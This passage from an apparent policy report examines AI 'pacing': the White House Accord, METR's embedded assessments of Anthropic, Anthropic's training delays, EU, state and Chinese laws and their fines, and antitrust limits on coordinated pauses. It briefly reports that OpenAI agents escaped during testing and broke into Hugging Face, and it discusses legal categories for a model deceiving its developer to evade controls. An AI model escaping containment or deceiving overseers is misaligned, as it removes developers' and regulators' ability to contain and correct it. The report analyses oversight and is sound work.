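Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes it possible to verify a slowdown but doesn't slow anything down. The two steps that would slow development depend on other companies and governments. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed the call for pacing the same day. Endorsing it was easy because it didn't oblige them to change any training schedule.

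### What the Accord says

Seventeen days later, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, so the title does not mean that the pact covers only machines smarter than people. The text fills one page, with a second page for signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of control:

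1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
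4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips the others use. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The six also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to Mascellino, the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

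The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The external auditor could discover a breach, but would report it to the company's own directors, and the Accord gives no outside body the power to act on the findings. The companies also decide how much the auditor examines, and Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that they can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that ignored the pact would risk damage to its reputation and the president's displeasure.

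Large corporations have similar layers for their financial accounts: internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. These work as well as they do partly because securities regulators can punish false accounts and investors can sue, but the Accord has no such penalties.

The accord also does not limit the pace of AI development. A company could set up all four layers, pass every audit and double the speed of its research without violating it. This is a large omission, given that four leaders of signatory companies had called for slower progress less than three weeks earlier. The omission may have been deliberate. On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

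The parties also disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026) observes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated the Accord as mission accomplished. If his reading prevails, the Accord could delay the laws it mentions. The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 had the opposite effect, because they gave legislators something to copy. A Congress that wanted to legislate could use the Accord's four layers in the same way.

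### Outsiders with office badges

Companies have kept their promise of embedded evaluators more clearly than any other. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. They can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses, but Anthropic can make them remove certain sensitive information first. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators: SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

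The September pledge formalized work already under way. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and its staff began an assessment inside the company on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. The pledge therefore required less change from Anthropic than it seemed to, which makes it shallower in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties. Still, resident evaluators with a right to publish go well beyond the outside testing companies offered under earlier pledges.

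OpenAI followed in mid-November, when it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. When companies are only months apart, a late report may be of little use to a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise.

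Evaluators also depend on company employees to talk to them frankly, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether they would. On 9 October the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

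Outsiders cannot determine who is right, because the evidence is internal messages about confidential matters. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher may break a disclosure rule while passing on something an evaluator ought to know. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably have fewer of them. OpenAI brought in METR as an embedded assessor about five weeks later, which may help if the agreement makes clear what staff can share.

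### What METR found

METR published two assessments of Anthropic that autumn. The first, on 20 October, reviewed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." If limited capability is the main protection, faster progress removes it sooner, which is a stronger argument for pacing than the Hugging Face incident alone.

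The second is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

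Much of the quantitative evidence comes from an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Measure | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
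| The same index under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

In one year, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken 1.9 years at the old rate. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called that estimate substantially uncertain.

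These figures can't show whether the September promises slowed anything. They cover roughly the year to October 2026, and a model released in October reflects decisions made months earlier. They are better used as a baseline. If Anthropic halved its current pace, it would be back at about the rate of 2024 and 2025, which few people considered slow at the time.

METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two was plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading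 indicator implied 1.97. Describing 1.97 as "not yet" 2 is accurate but misleading, and only someone with access to the private report could have pointed this out.

However, the public has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR could share its main findings freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether important findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

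Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair. A report that explained how the company had doubled its pace might help its rivals do the same, which would defeat the purpose of pacing. Anthropic could use the same reason to withhold evidence that is merely embarrassing, though METR's right to describe the redactions limits that. Even publishing the headline number may do some harm if, as in the race models, a competitor that learns it is falling behind cuts corners to catch up.

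The speed of reporting also matters. METR published its assessment 85 days after its staff began work. If it had been checking compliance with a limit on pace and a company had broken the limit on the first day, rivals might have waited about 12 weeks to find out. That is a long delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Permanent evaluators could raise an alarm much sooner if their agreements let them do so before they finish a full report.

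### What Anthropic held back

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. These were separate decisions, though some press accounts merged them into a single six-week delay to a release.

| Step | What it holds back | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | The start of a more powerful model | The public never saw the original schedule |
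| Pause general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Use by customers | Anthropic can still learn from the models |
| Delay full internal deployment of one model | Use by Anthropic's own staff | Limited use continued |
| Wait 14 days before a new frontier model assists capability research | Recursive self-improvement | Older models can still assist |
| Move more than 100 additional staff to safety work | Research on stronger models | AI does a growing share of that research |

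Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, comes closest to pacing. The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival.

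The delay looks smaller when compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic makes progress twice as fast as it used to, a year with a complete six-week stop would bring 92 weeks of progress at the old rate instead of 104, which is still about 1.8 times its earlier pace. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because other research continues while one training run waits.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has adopted about a sixth to a quarter of what it recommends. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer absurdly small. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In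 *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

Häggström assumes, for illustration, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, losing only the extra help the new one would have given. Waits matter most when each model is a much better researcher than the last, which is also when a company would be most tempted to skip them.

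Moving staff has a similar weakness. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and Nolan reports that the next group of more than 100 includes several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. A few years ago this would have slowed capability research considerably. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration, the pace now depends less on people and more on computing power than it did then. A commitment to shift a share of computing power from capability research to safety would be a better indication of pace than the number of staff moved.

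The steps still have some value because Anthropic took them without any promise from its rivals. In February the company had set two conditions for a delay, and Amodei did not say that the November delay met either one. Self-interest may explain part of the decision, since better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft. Investors did not seem to mind, and Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the market punishes every delay.

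### The other companies

There is less to report from the other companies. OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped, but that was before the September promises. Its clearest step since then has been to let outside assessors work inside the company. Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord, but there is little public sign that any of them has given outsiders comparable access or delayed a training run for the sake of pacing. They may have done so privately, but private restraint is of little use to a pact that depends on each company seeing its rivals hold back.

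The companies kept bringing out new models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, less than two weeks after signing the Accord. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI had GPT-6.2 models in use by the end of that month. On 10 November, Musk predicted that xAI's next major model would overtake one of Anthropic's best within two or three months.

None of this broke a promise, since no company had agreed to release fewer models. Releases are also a poor measure of pace, because the companies had probably begun work on most of these models before September. A slowdown that began that month might not show in public products until well into 2027. Musk's prediction is more informative, because two months after endorsing pacing he still described the competition as a race to overtake.

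### Three objections

David Sacks has challenged the companies to slow down themselves if they are so worried, without waiting for the government. He is partly right, because nothing prevents a company from delaying its own training run, as Anthropic showed in November. Schulman had also asked the labs for voluntary action in July. The usual reply is that a company that slows alone may lose its place to a less careful one. This is a strong argument against a long unilateral halt, but a weak one against a delay of a few weeks. If all the leading developers took steps as small as Anthropic's, none would lose much ground, and each would learn something about the others' intentions.

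Government may still be needed despite Sacks's challenge, because companies may need legal permission to agree on a common limit, and no private pact can force an unwilling rival to join. His position is also hard to reconcile with his praise for the president's Accord. If the companies have already accepted responsibility for safety, as he says, the Accord should have included the restraint he accuses them of failing to show.

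Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argues that AI companies should not police themselves. The chemical industry's record under Responsible Care supports this view. Nuclear power is the best counterexample, but its operators also faced a regulator that could close their plants. Amodei would agree with much of the criticism. He presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as a first step toward rules that he wants Congress to impose on every frontier developer.

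Amodei differs from his critics mainly over whether the voluntary steps do any good in the meantime. He believes in a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts a good practice and shames or tempts others into copying it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI announced embedded assessors a month after Anthropic did, which fits this account, but Altman had promised them in September and the Accord also called for outside evaluators.

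Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence and drawing others into the race. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he does not think the bargain is worth it. Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field, and that a company in second place can still raise standards, though less powerfully. His concession weakens the case for staying in front no matter what. But the argument depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by dropping back a few months, which we can't tell from his concession.

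The third objection is regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. Companies near the top have an obvious reason to favor audits and resident evaluators, which cost small companies proportionally more, and a limit on everyone's pace, which would tend to preserve the current ranking.

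But some of what Amodei asks for would hurt Anthropic. A waiting period on self-improvement would first constrain the companies with the strongest models. He also opposes using a federal law to block most stricter state laws, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. It would be odd for a company seeking protection to ask for either. The suspicion of regulatory capture is a good reason to have people outside the industry write the thresholds and choose the auditors, but not to reject limits altogether, because without them the same companies would go on setting their own pace.

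## Which binding rules do AI companies face, and would the penalties deter them?

Frontier developers already face binding rules in the European Union, California and China, and laws in New York and Illinois will add to them in 2027 and 2028. Most of these rules require companies to publish documents, test models and report accidents, and none limits how fast a company may improve its models. The fines are also small compared with the companies' sales. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic takes in revenue equal to California's maximum penalty about every eight minutes.

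| Law | In force | Does it restrain development? | How a breach comes to light | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Only through a voluntary code, by the company's own standard | Commission inspections, incident reports | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No | Public reports, incident reports, whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
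| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Public reports, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | In stages, 2027 and 2028 | No | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's generative AI rules | Since August 2023 | Public release only | Security assessment before launch | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) |

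### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models became legally binding on 2 August 2025. For the first year, however, the European Commission could not investigate a breach, order a remedy or impose a fine, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

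Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

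These duties are broad, so the European Commission had experts write a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission counts most of the relevant providers as signatories.

The safety chapter contains the closest thing in Western law to a duty to stop. A signatory agrees to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Each company decides what counts as acceptable, which was also the main weakness of the Seoul commitments. But under the AI Act, the Commission can ask to see the company's reasoning and can test the model, which nobody had the power to do under the Seoul commitments.

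It is doubtful that the Commission has enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organization Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. Cases will also take time. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules of procedure that give accused companies defense rights, which CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) calls tightly structured.

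The first large test may come soon. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after the agent escapes at both companies. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web.

Some lawyers think the Commission has no case. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. The Commission can reply that some duties start earlier, because a company must notify it as soon as the company knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. It would be strange to require notice of a model and then have no power over how the company contains it. The Act also covers "testing in real world conditions", though the drafters were thinking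 of planned trials and probably never considered a model that broke out of its test.

If the exemption covers these incidents, a company could keep its most dangerous work outside European law by using the model only internally. The Commission then could not inspect the models that help build their successors.

### Three state laws with one design

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and amendments to it in March 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois followed on 6 July. The laws' sponsors describe all three as the strongest in the country, and long passages are identical. All three apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and put most of the duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

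The full text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires such a developer to do five main things:

- It must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- It must publish a report, with a summary of its risk assessments, no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
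- It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The law's deadline for reports closes the gap in the voluntary commitments that let Google publish its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late. The law exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might still call a launch "experimental", but that would be hard to defend if the model had millions of users.

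The duty to follow the framework is weaker than it looks. The law requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and the security of model weights, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer may also change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop a promise to pause and start training before publishing either.

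The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control if either kills or injures someone, and harm involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Because the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, OpenAI might have had to report it only if its agents had deceived OpenAI in this sense. California's legislators narrowed the definition on purpose. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a late change to the bill that limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm." The European Code is better on this point because it has signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

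California law covers activity inside companies in a way that European law may not. The quarterly summaries it requires include models that no customer has used. It also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so it would give little help to a researcher in a dispute like the one at OpenAI in October.

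New York and Illinois copied this design and added to it. The amended text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further reporting rules, so the office could ask for more information without waiting for the legislature. The Act forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly names the company's owners and contacts, so filing it is closer to registering than to obtaining a license, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

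From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require a yearly audit by an outsider with no financial interest in the developer. The developer will pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor will examine the developer's internal controls and check whether it has published the required information and followed its own framework, even if that framework is weak. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days but may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details.

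### China

China is the only one of the five jurisdictions where a company normally needs official clearance before it launches. Under rules in force since August 2023, a developer whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The accompanying technical standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, many of them political. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

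Chinese law restrains release much more than American law does. But it exempts research on models that a company does not offer to the public in China, and the assessment mostly covers a model's outputs. A Chinese laboratory could train a model of any size, or use it to help build the next one, without registering anything. The authorities can suspend a service, which threatens a company more than a fine of 10 million yuan. They could surely stop a training run too, since the Chinese government rarely lacks legal means against a domestic company, but a foreign rival can't tell from the published rules when they would.

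### What the fines amount to

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $185 million a day.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Anthropic's sales at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| New York or Illinois, each day without a disclosure statement | $1,000 | Half a second |
| California, any violation; New York or Illinois, a first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
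| New York or Illinois, a repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, the fixed sum | €15 million (about $17 million) | A little over 2 hours |
| EU, 3% of turnover in 2025 | About $170 million | 22 hours |
| EU, 3% of turnover in 2026 | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |

The last two rows are estimates, because the EU bases its fine on the previous financial year's turnover. The 2025 figure is four times third-quarter revenue of $1.4 billion. The 2026 figure is calculated from the growth rates in the filing, assuming that fourth-quarter revenue matches the third. For a company with steady sales, 3 percent of a year's turnover is 11 days of revenue. A company growing as fast as Anthropic would pay much less relative to its current size. Its fine would be about a ninth as large if the decision came in December 2026 instead of January 2027.

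Legislators chose the low American figures deliberately. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. New York made the same cut and lowered its cap on repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of the computing power used for training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the fines could have reached 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent after that. For a $1 billion training run, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. The advantage of such a formula is that fines rise with the cost of training.

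Whether the state fines would deter a company depends on what it would gain from a breach. The fines enforce modest duties. A company that failed to publish a report would save some staff time and perhaps avoid some embarrassment, so a $1 million fine is probably enough to make most companies publish on time.

These penalties would probably be too small to enforce a slowdown. Suppose a law required a six-week delay like the one Anthropic adopted in November, and a company could raise its sales by 10 percent for six weeks by skipping it. At Anthropic's rate of sales, that would bring in about $780 million. If regulators caught one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed $3.1 billion to deter the company, which is twice the European maximum and more than a thousand times the American ones. Revenue overstates the gain, because computing power is expensive and Anthropic made an operating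 loss that quarter. If costs took half the extra revenue, a fine of about $1.6 billion would be enough, slightly above the EU maximum. If regulators caught every breach, much smaller fines would be enough.

The American caps apply "per violation", but the laws do not define how to count violations. A court that counted every misleading statement or late report separately could impose a larger total penalty. Even so, it would take 185 violations at $1 million each to equal one day of Anthropic's sales.

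### Sanctions that would cost more

The Commission can also ask a company to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. If Europe provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, an illustrative figure, losing that revenue would cost the company about $37 million a day, and after 41 days the loss would exceed the largest possible fine. Rivals would meanwhile sign up the company's customers, some of whom would not come back.

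A ban also works differently from a fine, which a company can treat as a price and pay out of what it earned by racing ahead. If a regulator can keep a model off the market, the company may not earn anything from having built it early. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a ban removes the temptation to race instead of just adding a cost to racing.

This sanction has limits. European businesses that depend on a model would object to losing it, especially if it is very useful. Withdrawal does not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or models that a company uses only for its own research, the use that matters most for the pace of development. American state attorneys general have no equivalent power under the three state laws and can only sue for money.

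### Washington

Congress has passed no law of this kind, and President Trump has dismissed calls for one. Much of the federal debate has been about whether to block state laws. In 2025 supporters of the industry sought a years-long ban on state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December Trump issued an executive order against state regulation, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions as background to New York's law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court. California's law expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

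Washington could also act more cooperatively by modeling a federal law on the three state laws. Such a law could take over without much disruption, because each state lets a company meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that the state finds at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include independent audits.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has called AI "a top priority". A bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University as saying that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the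 consequences of inaction and might work with Democrats on safety. Both could be right, because a few Republican votes would pass a bill but fall well short of overriding a veto.

### Amodei's five principles

The most detailed proposal from inside the industry is the one in Amodei's essay of 30 November. He wants a federal law with at least five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally. It would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
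2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give outsiders roughly the access that employees have.
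4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** One version is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block training, the speed limit and the pacing rule would all restrain development, which no American law now does. They also go beyond what Amodei proposed in June 2026. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could keep an unsafe model from being deployed. He thought stricter measures might become necessary, but wrote that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." By November he was asking for control over training as well. He would probably say both that the danger had grown a great deal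 in those five months and that his June proposal was already out of date when he published it.

The waiting period is the easier of the two speed rules to enforce. An embedded evaluator could compare the date a company finished a model with the records of what its researchers used. The rule's weak point is that it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could split one large advance into several small ones, none of them significant by itself. Regulators could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that completed a waiting period.

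A limit on the overall rate of progress would be much harder to enforce in court. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR considered any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times plausible. If the legal limit had been 1.5, Anthropic could have avoided any penalty by arguing that its speed-up was below that. Congress could cap something easier to measure, such as the computing power a company spends on training, but this would not cover better methods, which account for a good part of progress.

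Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to go further than federal law on frontier safety, though he would accept a single national rule on matters such as labeling or child safety. Amodei adds that complying with the federal law should not shield a company from liability.

### The case against binding rules

Regulators may get the rules wrong. In June, Amodei acknowledged that they often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that people can seldom foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. He concluded that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst dangers, and he supported disclosure laws in the meantime.

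Existing statutes offer some support for this worry. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the first version of the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The threshold of 10^26 operations will also cover more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently. California sensibly requires a state agency to review its definitions every year, though the agency can only recommend changes. A mistaken disclosure rule does little harm, but a mistaken power to block models could keep a useful medical tool from patients or let an administration punish a company it dislikes. To guard against such punishment, Amodei proposes a defined administrative process in place of secret decisions. That process would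 need courts willing to review its decisions.

Some critics fear that regulation will protect the largest companies. The state laws mostly avoid this by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from their heavier duties. The penalties are less fair, because they can take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A fine of $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue for a company that has just passed the threshold and 8 minutes for Anthropic. In Europe, the fixed sum of €15 million applies to any provider with revenue below €500 million, so a start-up with €100 million in revenue could owe 15 percent of it. A fine set purely as a share of revenue would remove this bias.

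The most influential objection in Washington is that domestic rules would let China catch up. This is a weak argument against current laws, because writing the reports they require hardly slows anyone down. It is a stronger argument against the speed limit. If research stopped completely during each wait, two full 90-day waits would use up most of the seven-month American lead that Finke cites.

Amodei's reply is to slow China as well. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese developers from renting data centers abroad, and crack down on "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. These measures might preserve the gap while both sides slow down. But they depend on customs officers and security teams as much as on the law, and a government that sees the restrictions as an attack has less reason to agree to restrain itself.

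The last objection is that legislation takes too long. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, about 19 months later. The Illinois audits begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. Anthropic's models will have improved greatly in that time if they keep improving at the rate METR estimated. In their joint statement, published by the New York State Assembly in September 2026, the laws' own sponsors wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They asked the frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" among themselves at once, with outsiders to verify it, while legislators kept working on the law.

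## May competitors agree to slow down, and can their promises be enforced in court?

American competition law lets rival AI companies cooperate on a good deal of safety work, but a firm agreement among them to slow down would invite lawsuits and possibly prosecution. A company that makes a promise alone avoids this problem, and several existing laws could hold it to that promise. Hardly anyone has used these laws against an AI company over safety, though, and most would punish a misleading statement without requiring the company to show the restraint it promised.

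### Why a pause looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost any business agreement restrains trade somehow, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements between competitors are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

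*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause takes the form of a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said such limits are ordinarily illegal per se. It made an exception for the colleges because teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules. AI companies sell their products without agreeing on anything, so that exception fits them badly. They could argue instead that judges have too little experience with safety pauses to condemn them automatically. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that courts sometimes accept this kind of argument.

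Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a justification. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with frontier AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But the Court rejected the engineers' defense even though a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer.

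### The Gary dinners

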